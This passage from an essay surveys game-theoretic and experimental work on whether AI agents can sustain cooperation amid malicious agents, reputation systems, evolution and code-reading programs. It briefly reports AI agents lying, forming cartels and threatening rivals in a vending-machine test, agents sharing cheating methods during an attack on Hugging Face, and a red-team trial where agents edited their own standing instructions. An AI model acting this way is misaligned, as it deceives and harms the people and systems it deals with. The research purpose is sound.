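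The proof shows that if an agent has seen k bits, any one other agent's type can have changed the probabilities of what it saw by at most √(k/(mN)) on average. In a population of a million with an m of 1 per cent, that limit is 14 percentage points after 100 rounds. It follows that with a δ of 0.99 and the usual payoffs, selfish agents can cooperate at most 56 per cent of the time in a population of a million, and 5.6 per cent in a population of 100 million. This bound on cooperation is rough, and it gets weaker as m falls.

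### Passing on names

Cooperation can be restored if agents tell each other who has cheated. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplest scheme, each agent keeps a blacklist of agents it believes have cheated. When two agents meet, they exchange lists, and each then cooperates unless the other is on its list. News of a cheat spreads as fast as contagion does, reaching roughly twice as many agents each round, but agents stop cooperating only with the cheat. The condition for cooperation becomes that (1 − δ) log N is small. The table gives the approximate δ that selfish agents need with the usual payoffs when few agents are malicious.

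| Population | Each pair keeps its own record | Agents share blacklists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.97 |

In a population of a million, an agent now has to expect about 30 rounds instead of a million.

Benign agents also benefit from sharing reports, even though they may not need the threat of punishment to cooperate. In a population of a million, a malicious agent can keep finding new victims almost indefinitely if the others remember only their own experiences. When they share blacklists, it exploits about twenty agents before nearly everyone has heard of it.

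Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation still fails unless a message can include a good or bad mark for a substantial fraction of the population. This requirement is hard for people to meet, but software can quickly send one bit for each of a million agents, which comes to only 125 kilobytes.

Simple blacklists have two weaknesses even when every report is true. The first is that an agent that punishes a cheat also defects, and could be blacklisted for it. Listing only agents that defect while their partner cooperates fixes this. The second, which is harder to fix, arises when an agent's list grows until it thinks nearly everybody is malicious. It then expects to meet the few remaining cooperators so rarely that it would rather cheat them. Others may anticipate this, or worry that somebody else has heard bad news, and cooperation can unravel. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's full solution, agents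 cooperate only after they learn from messages that enough of the population isn't malicious, and those that didn't learn it in time are excused. They admit that these strategies are too complicated to describe how anyone really behaves.

### Rewards and penalties

Knowing who cheated is useful only if the others can make the cheater worse off than themselves. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that this is often impossible in large populations.

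Suppose 100 agents can each contribute to a shared resource. Each contributor loses 3 points, and the other 99 agents gain a total of 5, divided equally. If 90 agents contribute, each contributor ends up with about 1.5 points and each of the other ten with about 4.5. If the contributors reward one another with points, their average stays at 1.5 at best, because every point one receives comes from another. An agent that neither contributes nor gives rewards still gets 4.5. A compulsory fine of 4 points for not contributing would cut that to 0.5 and make contributing the better choice.

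Sugaya and Wolitzky call an action *population dominant* if any agent that takes it earns more than the population's average by at least c times the share of agents doing something else, where c is a fixed amount. Neither contributing nor paying is such an action. If some agents are committed to a population dominant action and their number is hard to predict, selfish agents will nearly always take it too. The limit on welfare has the same formula as in anonymous populations, for much the same reason, and again no amount of patience or monitoring removes it.

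When agents in the prisoner's dilemma have names, they can defect against a known defector and cooperate with each other. The defector then gets 1 while the others get 3 from cooperating, so defection is no longer population dominant. Patient selfish agents can therefore cooperate despite the malicious ones if everyone can see everything.

Shunning can fail to punish a defector when help also benefits bystanders. Suppose that helping a partner costs C, gives the partner B, and gives every bystander X, as when an agent fixes a fault in software that all of them use. In a population of 100 agents grouped in pairs, one agent defects, its partner refuses to help it, and the other 98 help their partners. The defector receives X from all 98. Each of the 98 receives X from only 96, plus B − C from its own pair. The defector is therefore better off than they are if 2X is more than B − C. Sugaya and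 Wolitzky prove that X = (B − C)/2 separates populations where patient selfish agents can cooperate from those where they can't.

Rewards do work if they come from outside the group. A single rich payer, or several payers that everyone knows to be rational, can induce selfish agents to contribute by paying those that do. This also fails if each payer might be committed to never paying. The company that runs a platform could pay the rewards, or it could impose the fines.

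### What a record should show

Agents often see only part of a partner's history. In Heller and Mohlin's model, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees a small random sample of that partner's past actions. Most agents are selfish and very patient, but a tiny share are committed to fixed strategies. Whether cooperation can survive depends on whether defecting is more tempting against a cooperator or a defector.

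With the usual payoffs, it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Heller and Mohlin call this an *offensive* dilemma, and they prove that universal defection is then the only stable outcome, however many actions agents see. Agents with bad records are likelier to defect again. A selfish agent that cooperates some of the time, to protect its own record, therefore does best to cooperate with partners that have *bad* records and cheat those with good ones, since cheating a cooperator gains more. A bad record then brings better treatment, so an agent that always defects does better than everyone else. (The proof assumes that agents base their choices only on the partner's record. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible.)

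If junk results do damage, so that the victim gets −4 instead of 0, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 5 by defecting against a defector. In this *defensive* dilemma, cooperation can last if agents see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, only some of them defect. If all of them did, each defection would lead to at least two more, and defection would spread.

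A fuller record doesn't necessarily help. The table shows whether cooperation can last when agents see at least two of a partner's past meetings.

| What the record shows | Usual payoffs | Junk does damage |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actions | No | Yes |
| Whether both agents cooperated | No | Yes |
| Both agents' actions | No | Yes |
| The partner's actions towards cooperators only | Yes | Yes |

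The second row describes a record of disputes that doesn't identify who was at fault. With the usual payoffs, cheating gains 2 points and each retaliation by a later partner takes away 3, so deterring cheating takes an average of at least two-thirds of a retaliation per offence. But the record marks the victim as well as the cheat, and later partners retaliate against both, so each offence leads to at least four-thirds of a new one and disputes multiply. If junk does damage, each retaliation takes away 7 points, that minimum falls to four-sevenths, and disputes die out.

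The kind of record in the last row can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma because agents can defect against a known defector without damaging their own records. It resembles the repair to Sugaya and Wolitzky's blacklists. A platform could easily adopt it by excluding from its ratings how an agent treated partners that cheated. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because universal defection remains a possible outcome under all four kinds of record.

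### Discarded names and multiple names

A bad reputation does not punish an agent that can drop its name and register another. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the early internet. They found that considerable cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. They also prove that no other arrangement does significantly better in a large population where members come and go, can change their names, and occasionally make mistakes. The social cost in the title is that honest newcomers are treated poorly too.

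Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, study agents that can leave a partner at any time and start again with a stranger who knows nothing about them. A cheat can therefore keep changing partners and never face retaliation. They propose a "hazing" period, in which new partners forgo some of the gains from cooperation. In the search-result game, two opening rounds in which both send junk are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least about 0.62. A cheat then earns 1, 1 and 5 before it has to start again, an average of 2.33 a round, while a patient honest agent eventually earns 3 a round. With a δ of 0.9, hazing lowers each honest partner's total from 30 to 26.2. Fleischmann and colleagues prove that finding the hazing period that sacrifices the least payoff is computationally hard in general, but give a workable method for cases where the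 agents aim for the highest combined payoff.

Hazing deters selfish agents but only slows malicious ones, which exploit somebody every third round instead of every round. An attacker can remove even that protection by running three agents at staggered times, so that one of them has always just finished its hazing.

*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on the problem, lists "payments for identifiers" as another option. The fee for a name has to match what an agent can steal under it before the name becomes worthless. With shared blacklists in a population of a million, a patient selfish agent could gain about 36 points more than an honest one before enough agents had heard of it. A fee of 36 points would remove the incentive to cheat, but it would cost every honest newcomer twelve rounds of earnings. A saboteur that doesn't care about money would pay it anyway, though a thousand names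 would cost it 36,000 points.

An attacker with many accounts can replace any that are blacklisted. It can also keep some honest until they have good records, use others to cheat, and have them all vouch for each other. Majority rule fails too. If agents believe whatever is reported most often, an attacker facing 100 honest agents needs only 101 accounts, and the attackers in Microsoft's test added theirs through ordinary registration. The limits on saboteurs from distributed computing have the same weakness, because they are based on the number of members and hold only if one attacker can't pose as many. Blacklists and ratings therefore depend on someone keeping accounts scarce, either by charging for them or by tying each one to a person or company that would be slow to replace.

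### False reports

Simple blacklists are easy to abuse. If agents believe every list they receive, a single false accusation would spread as fast as a true one, and the victim would lose nearly all its partners without having done anything wrong.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's more complicated scheme makes lying harder by having agents attach the source to each report. For example, an agent might report that Alice heard from Bob that Carol cheated David. Agents trust a report about Carol only if it reached them through a chain of agents that doesn't include Carol. Since both parties to a meeting see what happened, one liar can't change what the others conclude about it. But Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that malicious agents say what serves their own interest, and describe them as "uncooperative and selfish, but not malevolent". They leave open what happens when agents lie to cause harm.

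Reports also need a route that a liar doesn't control. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) considers agents that can see and talk to only their neighbours in a network. When one of them cheats, its neighbours have to get the news to everybody else. Benso proves that a folk theorem holds for every such game, apart from some degenerate ones, if and only if the network is *2-connected*, meaning that it stays connected if any single agent is removed. A ring is 2-connected, but a line isn't, nor is a star in which every message goes through a central agent, because an agent that forms the only link between two parts of the network can suppress or change the reports that pass between them.

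In a 2-connected network, news can always travel by a route that avoids any one liar. Benso's agents send each message to several neighbours at once, with a random number attached as a key. They can recognise some lies by their timing, since an agent that reports a distant event before news of it could have arrived must have made the report up. When a neighbour spots a lie, it passes on the false message's key so that others can disregard the message.

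The theorem covers only one deviator at a time. Two saboteurs on opposite sides of a ring of ten agents can separate the other eight into two groups of four and tell each group a different story. Guarding against more saboteurs requires more independent communication routes between agents, and an attacker with many identities may be able to control all of them.

### Gossip among language models

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can build reputations by talking. In each round of the main game, one agent decided whether to give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. No pair met twice, so helping could benefit an agent only if others heard about it. In some runs, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts told every agent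 to maximise its own long-term payoff, so the agents were selfish by instruction. The table shows how often they helped when the game had no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
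| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model. Six of the eight never cooperated without it, as theory predicts for selfish agents that expect never to meet again. The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models also mostly stopped helping when the game had a known last round, while some chat models continued. When agents saw a defection, the reasoning models usually criticised it, but the chat models mostly posted neutral comments, which do little to warn the next donor.

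The researchers then added an agent that always defected and never posted anything. The other agents still learned of its defections from its victims' reports, and they helped it less and less as those reports accumulated.

A harder test used two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents checking public reports against their own experience and discounting accusations that didn't fit. The result is encouraging, but the attack was rather crude, because defecting every time gave each partner firsthand evidence against the colluders. Colluders that helped most partners and slandered a single rival would leave far less evidence.

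The setting also favoured gossip because every message reached every agent, no agent could change its name, and each agent decided whether to help only four times. The results for Qwen3, Gemini and Kimi varied widely over five runs. All eight models are well behind the current frontier, and the experiment doesn't show how newer ones would cope with more careful liars.

Cooperation dropped sharply when the messages were replaced with a single bit, 0 or 1, unless the agents had been told which digit was good. Even when they had been told, several models did worse than with full sentences. Sugaya and Wolitzky needed long messages because each had to cover many agents. But in this experiment each message concerned one donor, and the sentences seem to have helped by explaining what the donor did and whether the sender approved.

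### Trusting too much and too little

Two of Anthropic's experiments show opposite errors in judging what others report. In the first, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each described part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. When the rate of lying was set higher, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

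The listeners that did badly were too trusting. In the other experiment, where groups of four had to pool scattered facts before a vote, agents failed partly because they trusted too little and disregarded a colleague whose facts contradicted what all four already believed. Anthropic points out that human groups have the same weakness. People often don't mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once the group seems to agree.

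More suspicion would therefore help agents deal with the lying scout but hurt them when a lone colleague is right. Suppose that 10 per cent of agents are malicious and always contradict the group. If an honest agent has a private fact that contradicts the group 5 per cent of the time, a lone dissenter is honest with probability (0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1), or about 31 per cent. If honest agents have such facts 30 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 73 per cent. With the same share of malicious agents, the group should be wary of the dissenter in the first case and probably listen in the second.

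Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can get better at detecting lies without starting to ignore dissent. But the lying scout was the easier case, because its report could be checked against those of the other scouts. When only one agent knows a fact, the others have little except that agent's record by which to judge its report, and Anthropic notes that today's agents start with "no reputation to lose".

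## Whether defection spreads through a population

The analysis so far assumes a fixed malicious share m, set by how many agents an attacker deploys. But defection can also start with very few agents and spread. If agents that cheat earn more for their owners than agents that don't, other owners will copy them, and cooperation can disappear even if no agent is malicious.

Behaviour can spread among AI agents because people copy the successful ones. A user switches to the assistant that did well for a friend, a company borrows a rival's instructions, and a developer retrains a model on whatever scored highest. Anderson describes a case in which retraining went wrong. Anthropic had trained Claude to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. In a test where agents ran competing vending-machine businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic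 left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

### Resisting a rare newcomer

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a test for whether a strategy can hold its ground when successful strategies spread. Write u(S,T) for the payoff to an agent that plays S with a partner that plays T. S is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* if, whatever other strategy T the newcomers play, at least one of these conditions holds:

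1. u(S,S) > u(T,S)

2. u(S,S) = u(T,S), while u(S,T) > u(T,T)

A rare newcomer playing T nearly always meets agents playing S, so the first condition compares how well the two strategies do against S. If they do equally well, the one that does better against T has the higher average payoff.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and a discount factor δ of 0.9, unconditional cooperation is not evolutionarily stable, because a defector earns 50 among unconditional cooperators, who earn 30 with each other. Neither tit-for-tat nor unconditional cooperation can invade a population that always defects. Defectors earn 10 against each other, while tit-for-tat earns 9 against a defector and an unconditional cooperator earns 0. Defectors cannot invade a tit-for-tat population either, because they earn 14 against tit-for-tat, which earns 30 against itself. But tit-for-tat and unconditional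 cooperation each earn 30 against themselves and each other, so tit-for-tat has no advantage over unconditional cooperation and is not evolutionarily stable.

The definition only considers rare newcomers, but developers can change a large share of a population overnight. A population playing tit-for-tat can withstand most such changes, because defectors earn more than tit-for-tat only when they make up over 94 per cent of the population, the same threshold as with grim trigger. A defecting population is much easier to tip, because tit-for-tat has to reach only 6 per cent. A developer that ran 6 per cent of a platform's agents could start a shift to cooperation with one update, provided that agents recognise their partners and deal with them for long enough.

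### Why no strategy is safe for good

Axelrod argued that strategies based on reciprocal cooperation are evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy (one that chooses its moves without randomising) is evolutionarily stable.

Every strategy has look-alikes, which behave differently only in situations that don't arise in a population using that strategy. Which of them does better depends on which other strategies are present, and no strategy can do better than all its look-alikes against every possible third party. For example, tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so in a population of tit-for-tat agents it behaves exactly as they do. If a few suspicious agents join that defect in the first round and copy their partner from then on, tit-for-tat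 gets caught in alternating retaliation with them and earns 23.7, while tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection and earns 27. If the newcomers instead defect in every other round, starting with the first, tit-for-tat still earns 23.7 but tit-for-two-tats earns only 14.2.

Mistakes change this result. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, when agents always have some chance of erring, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Tit-for-tat fails this test too, because after a partner's accidental defection, an agent that retaliates earns 26.3 from then on, while one that forgives earns 30. Always defecting passes the test. So does a version of grim trigger in which any defection, including the agent's own, ends cooperation for good, but a population that plays it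 will soon be defecting. Evolutionary stability therefore does not guarantee cooperation.

### How cooperators let defectors in

García and van Veelen (2016) found, in *In and out of equilibrium I*, that the game without mistakes has no evolutionarily stable strategies but many neutrally stable ones. A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare newcomer does better, though some may do equally well. Newcomers that do equally well can make it possible for another strategy to invade, which van Veelen calls an *indirect invasion*. For example, unconditional cooperators can spread by chance in a tit-for-tat population because they do as well as tit-for-tat. Once there are enough of them, defectors can invade by exploiting them.

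Suppose each strategy's share of the population is multiplied every generation by the ratio of its payoff to the average payoff. Suppose also that unconditional cooperators have, by chance, reached 89 per cent of the population when a few defectors appear.

| Generation | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | Always defects | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 29.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 82% | 8% | 28.9 |
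| 10 | 8% | 43% | 49% | 21.6 |
| 15 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 10.4 |

By generation 15, tit-for-tat has fallen just below the 6 per cent it needs to recover, and defection takes over completely.

Defectors can begin to spread when there are still too few unconditional cooperators for them to take over. They start to grow when unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, or about 44 per cent, but with these payoffs they take over only if that share has drifted up to about 88 per cent. If it has reached only 60 per cent, defectors peak at about 25 per cent of the population in generation 25 and then die out, because few unconditional cooperators are left to exploit and enough tit-for-tat agents remain to out-earn the defectors.

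In a population of 1,000, a single unconditional cooperator has about a 1 in 880 chance of multiplying to 88 per cent of the population through random drift alone. However, *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that tit-for-tat, unlike unconditional cooperation, requires effort to interpret a partner's last move. If that effort lowers an agent's payoff, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than tit-for-tat agents, and their spread no longer depends on luck.

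AI agents that cooperate conditionally might have to spend computing time checking their partners' work. A conditional cooperator earns 9 points more than an unconditional one with a malicious partner, so if m is the share of malicious agents, checking is worth at most 9m points per partner. If m is 1 per cent, that is 0.09 points out of about 30, or 0.3 per cent of earnings. An owner who could save more than that by switching the checks off would do so, and the incentive grows as malicious agents become rarer. A small but steady supply of malicious agents therefore benefits the others in one way, by giving them a reason to keep checking.

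Defecting populations can also be invaded indirectly. Suspicious agents, which defect first and then copy their partner, behave just like unconditional defectors when everyone defects, so they can drift in. Once suspicious agents make up about a tenth of the population, an agent that cooperates twice before it starts copying does better than everyone else. When δ is 0.9, defectors need far more drift than this to invade a tit-for-tat population.

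García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of hundreds of agents whose strategies could become arbitrarily complex by chance. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the moves out of an equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. They conclude that smarter strategies won't end the cycles, and that the way new strategies arise has more influence on the level of cooperation.

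Theory shows that a cooperative population can always evolve away from cooperation, but not that it will do so soon. In the model of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), cooperation is generally stable, and mutations make it more robust against neutral newcomers. This effect of mutations is plausible if the mutants include enough defectors to keep unconditional cooperators rare.

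### Signals that cooperators can recognise

Cooperators can also invade a defecting population if they recognise each other. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described how a "secret handshake" would make this possible even when agents meet only once. Suppose a few agents send a signal that the others ignore, cooperate with anyone who sends it back, and defect otherwise. They earn 1 when they meet a defector, as defectors do, but 3 when they meet each other, so they spread however rare they are at first.

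The signal then becomes worth faking. A mimic that sends it and defects earns 5 with an honest signaller, while honest signallers earn 3 with each other. Mimics spread until the signal no longer indicates cooperation and everyone is defecting again. A new signal can restart the process, but it too works only until mimics copy it.

In the stag hunt, agents that exchange the handshake and then hunt stag together earn 2 each, instead of the 1 they would get from hunting hare. A mimic that gives the handshake and then hunts hare still gets only 1, so selfish agents have no reason to fake it and the population can keep hunting stag. Malicious agents might fake it anyway to leave their partners with nothing.

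Among AI agents, mimics may quickly copy the signal. If it is a phrase or a writing style, anyone who sees it can add it to another agent's instructions within minutes, and it may end up in the training data for the next models.

### Malicious agents that don't have to win

In evolutionary models, strategies that earn too little die out, so a defector among tit-for-tat agents would soon vanish. But an attacker who deploys malicious agents can fund them with outside money and replace each one that fails, for as long as the damage seems worth the expense. Evolutionary stability therefore protects a population against imitation of the attacker but does not remove the attacker.

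Fixed agents can also be helpful. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, add bots that never change their behaviour to a network of ordinary players. Each player either cooperates or defects with all its neighbours, and tends to copy neighbours that earn more. Neutral bots give their neighbours nothing, while reciprocating bots give cooperators the payoff for mutual cooperation and defectors the payoff for mutual defection.

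In the main example, 800 players and bots have four neighbours each, and the payoffs match a game in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by 2 and raises the neighbour's by 7. Without bots, defection is more common than cooperation in the long run. According to the paper's formula, cooperation becomes more common when reciprocating bots make up about 5 per cent of the network, or when neutral bots make up about 17 per cent. Cooperation peaks when bots make up between 40 and 50 per cent, at a slightly lower share for reciprocating bots than for neutral ones.

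Even neutral bots help because they separate cooperators from defectors that would exploit them. Too many bots also separate cooperators from each other and from defectors that might have copied them. Fu and colleagues assume that payoffs only weakly influence whom players copy, and they model no malicious agents. If the bots in their formula always defect, cooperation in this example stays below half at every share of bots. The optimal share was derived for well-meaning bots, and reaching it would require a very large number of them.

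### Evolving populations of language-model agents

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four language models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, following a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Twelve simulated agents, each with one of the three attitudes, then played matches of 1,000 rounds. After each set of matches, a copy of one agent replaced an agent picked at random, and successful agents were more likely to be copied. This continued until all twelve agents had the same attitude.

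The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive across 500 runs with the simplest prompt. If attitude made no difference to earnings, the figures would be 33 per cent with four aggressive agents at the start and 67 per cent with eight. In the runs with mistakes, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

| Model that wrote the strategies | 4 of 12 aggressive, no mistakes | 4 of 12, with mistakes | 8 of 12, no mistakes | 8 of 12, with mistakes |
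|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

When agents made no mistakes, aggression usually died out even if two-thirds of them started with it. Mistakes removed most of cooperation's advantage, probably because many of the cooperative strategies retaliate and so punish each other's errors.

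When Claude criticised and rewrote its own strategies, aggressive agents won 59 per cent of the mistake-free runs that began with eight of them, up from 12 per cent without the rewriting. But the aggressive strategies had also become much more cooperative, since they earned 2.4 points a round with each other, compared with 1.0 before. The simulation also had no mutation, so an attitude that died out could not come back, and unconditional cooperators had little time to spread by chance.

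*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much less cooperation in larger groups. The study simulated 512 users, each with an agent that ran on one of three models and was instructed to serve either itself or the group. Users compared results with a random peer and tended to copy the peer's model and instruction if the peer had done better. The agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, they could contribute to a shared pot. In the collective risk game, at least half had to contribute to avert a disaster, and in the common pool game, they harvested a resource that could run out. The results are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best).

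| Game | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Same, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |

In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of 4 and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more by chance, so some consist entirely of group-minded agents. These agents earn a lot, so other users copy them. Willis and colleagues think this kept cooperation going.

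Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict between the two studies but doesn't resolve it. The studies use different games, which may explain much of the conflict. An agent with one partner can withhold cooperation from that partner alone, which is impossible in an anonymous group of 64. Both studies assume that people copy whatever works best. Real users may stay with a familiar brand or never learn how others are doing, which would slow this copying.

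The outcome can also depend on the population's starting mix. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) modelled competition between agents instructed to cooperate, to deceive or to maximise their payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, the payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix.

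Tests of fixed agents can't show what competition between them would produce. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that language models cooperated more as payoffs grew to ordinary whole numbers. But in its evolutionary model, the same increase helped defectors, because larger payoff differences make imitation more selective.

### Benign agents that others turn

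Defection can also spread among AI agents, whether or not it earns more, when a benign agent reads a message from another agent and starts to behave badly itself.

*Agents of Chaos* reports unsafe practices that passed from one agent to another during a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents could edit their own standing instructions, so a harmful change could outlast the conversation that caused it. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how common they were.

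In the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part, and used methods that other agents had shared. Anderson thinks the behaviour probably spread from agent to agent, but cautions that the agents that found the shared message board were probably already trying to cheat, so the board may have encouraged cheating more than it caused it. Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that this kind of spread is currently easy to mitigate.

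An outbreak of defection grows if each defecting agent converts more than one other, on average, before its owner repairs it. If a defector messages 20 benign agents a day, each has a 2 per cent chance of being converted, and the owner repairs the defector after two days, it converts 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out. If the repair takes five days, it converts 2 others and the outbreak grows. If repaired agents are as vulnerable as before, the growing outbreak levels off when about half the population is defecting.

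Evolutionary stability doesn't stop defection from spreading when messages from turned agents can turn others, because turned agents multiply even if they earn less than everyone else. Tit-for-tat doesn't help much either, because an agent that retaliates against a turned partner but keeps reading its messages can still turn. It has to cut off contact as well.

Defection can also spread without a chain of messages. Anderson points out that many agents may read the same website or work on the same codebase, and that harmful content there could make them all defect at once. Defectors would then no longer be rare, and the population may pass a threshold it would never have reached by drift.

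The spread of defection undermines models that give each agent a fixed type. Those models treat m as a fixed property of the population, but it depends partly on how much agents influence each other. A good record is also weaker evidence that a partner will keep cooperating. If types are fixed, one cooperative round proves that a partner isn't an unconditional defector. But if a benign partner has a 1 per cent chance of starting to defect in each round, it has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at some point in the next 100 rounds, however well it has behaved so far.

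Cooperation between two agents can survive a high risk that one of them will be turned, provided the stakes stay the same. With the usual payoffs and a δ of 0.9, a selfish agent prefers grim trigger to defecting at once until its partner's chance of turning reaches about 31 per cent a round, because it loses only one round's cooperation if the partner turns. The danger is greater when an agent has trusted its partner with more and more over time, since an attacker who turns the partner can exploit that trust.

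Permanent punishment is also harder to justify when attackers can take over benign agents. Grim trigger and lasting blacklists make sense against an agent that will always defect, but they also shut out a benign agent after its owner has repaired it. Letting a repaired agent back in requires evidence of the repair from someone else, because an agent still under an attacker's control can also claim to be repaired.

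## Agents that can read each other's code or bind themselves

An agent that could read its partner's code would not need a record of the partner's past behaviour or reports from others about it. Suppose the two agents that swap search results are short programs that meet only once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each receives the other's source code before choosing. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, pointed out that a program can serve both as a set of instructions and as a file that other programs can read and compare. Each agent's owner chooses a program instead of an action. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither owner could do better by submitting a different one.

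Tennenholtz's program cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 3 each. An owner who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

Malicious agents make little difference to this result. A program that always defects is not a copy, so Tennenholtz's program defects against it and gets 1, the most anyone can get from such a partner. If a share m of partners always defect and the rest run Tennenholtz's program, an agent that also runs it earns 3(1 − m) + m on average, while one that runs anything else earns at most 1. Selfish agents should therefore run it whenever m is below 100 per cent. Without access to the code, selfish agents never cooperate in a single meeting, and benign ones always cooperate only up to an m of 50 per cent. A mimic can fake a secret handshake and then defect, but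 here the signal is the entire program, so a mimic that copied it exactly would cooperate.

The same exactness makes the program fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that if one copy's code has an added comment, the two versions defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A version in C++ and a version in Python also defect against each other. If ten developers each wrote their own version and supplied a tenth of the agents, nine out of ten random meetings would end in mutual defection, even though every agent was willing to cooperate.

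Checking only part of the code does not solve the problem. In an interview, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched each other's code for particular words. As he remembered it, the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

Programs that compare code can also enforce unfair terms. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that such programs can support many unequal outcomes as well as equal ones. Suppose one owner insists that its program cooperate 60 per cent of the time while its partner's always cooperates. The first owner averages 3.8 and the second 1.8. The second should still accept, because it would get only 1 by refusing.

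### Cooperation by proof

A less fragile program would respond to what its partner does rather than how its partner's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one such program, called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

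No partner can exploit FairBot, even one that has read its code. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its partner will cooperate. As long as the axioms are sound, anything provable from them is true, so no such proof exists for a partner that will defect.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is much harder to see. Their decisions appear circular, since the first needs a proof about the second, whose behaviour depends on a proof about the first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

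The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose you can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then it is true. By the theorem, you can then prove the statement itself. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a consistent set of axioms cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It can prove this only for statements that it can also prove outright.

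For two FairBots, the argument goes as follows:

1. The first program's code shows that if there is a proof that the second cooperates, the first will cooperate.
2. The second program's code shows the same thing the other way round.
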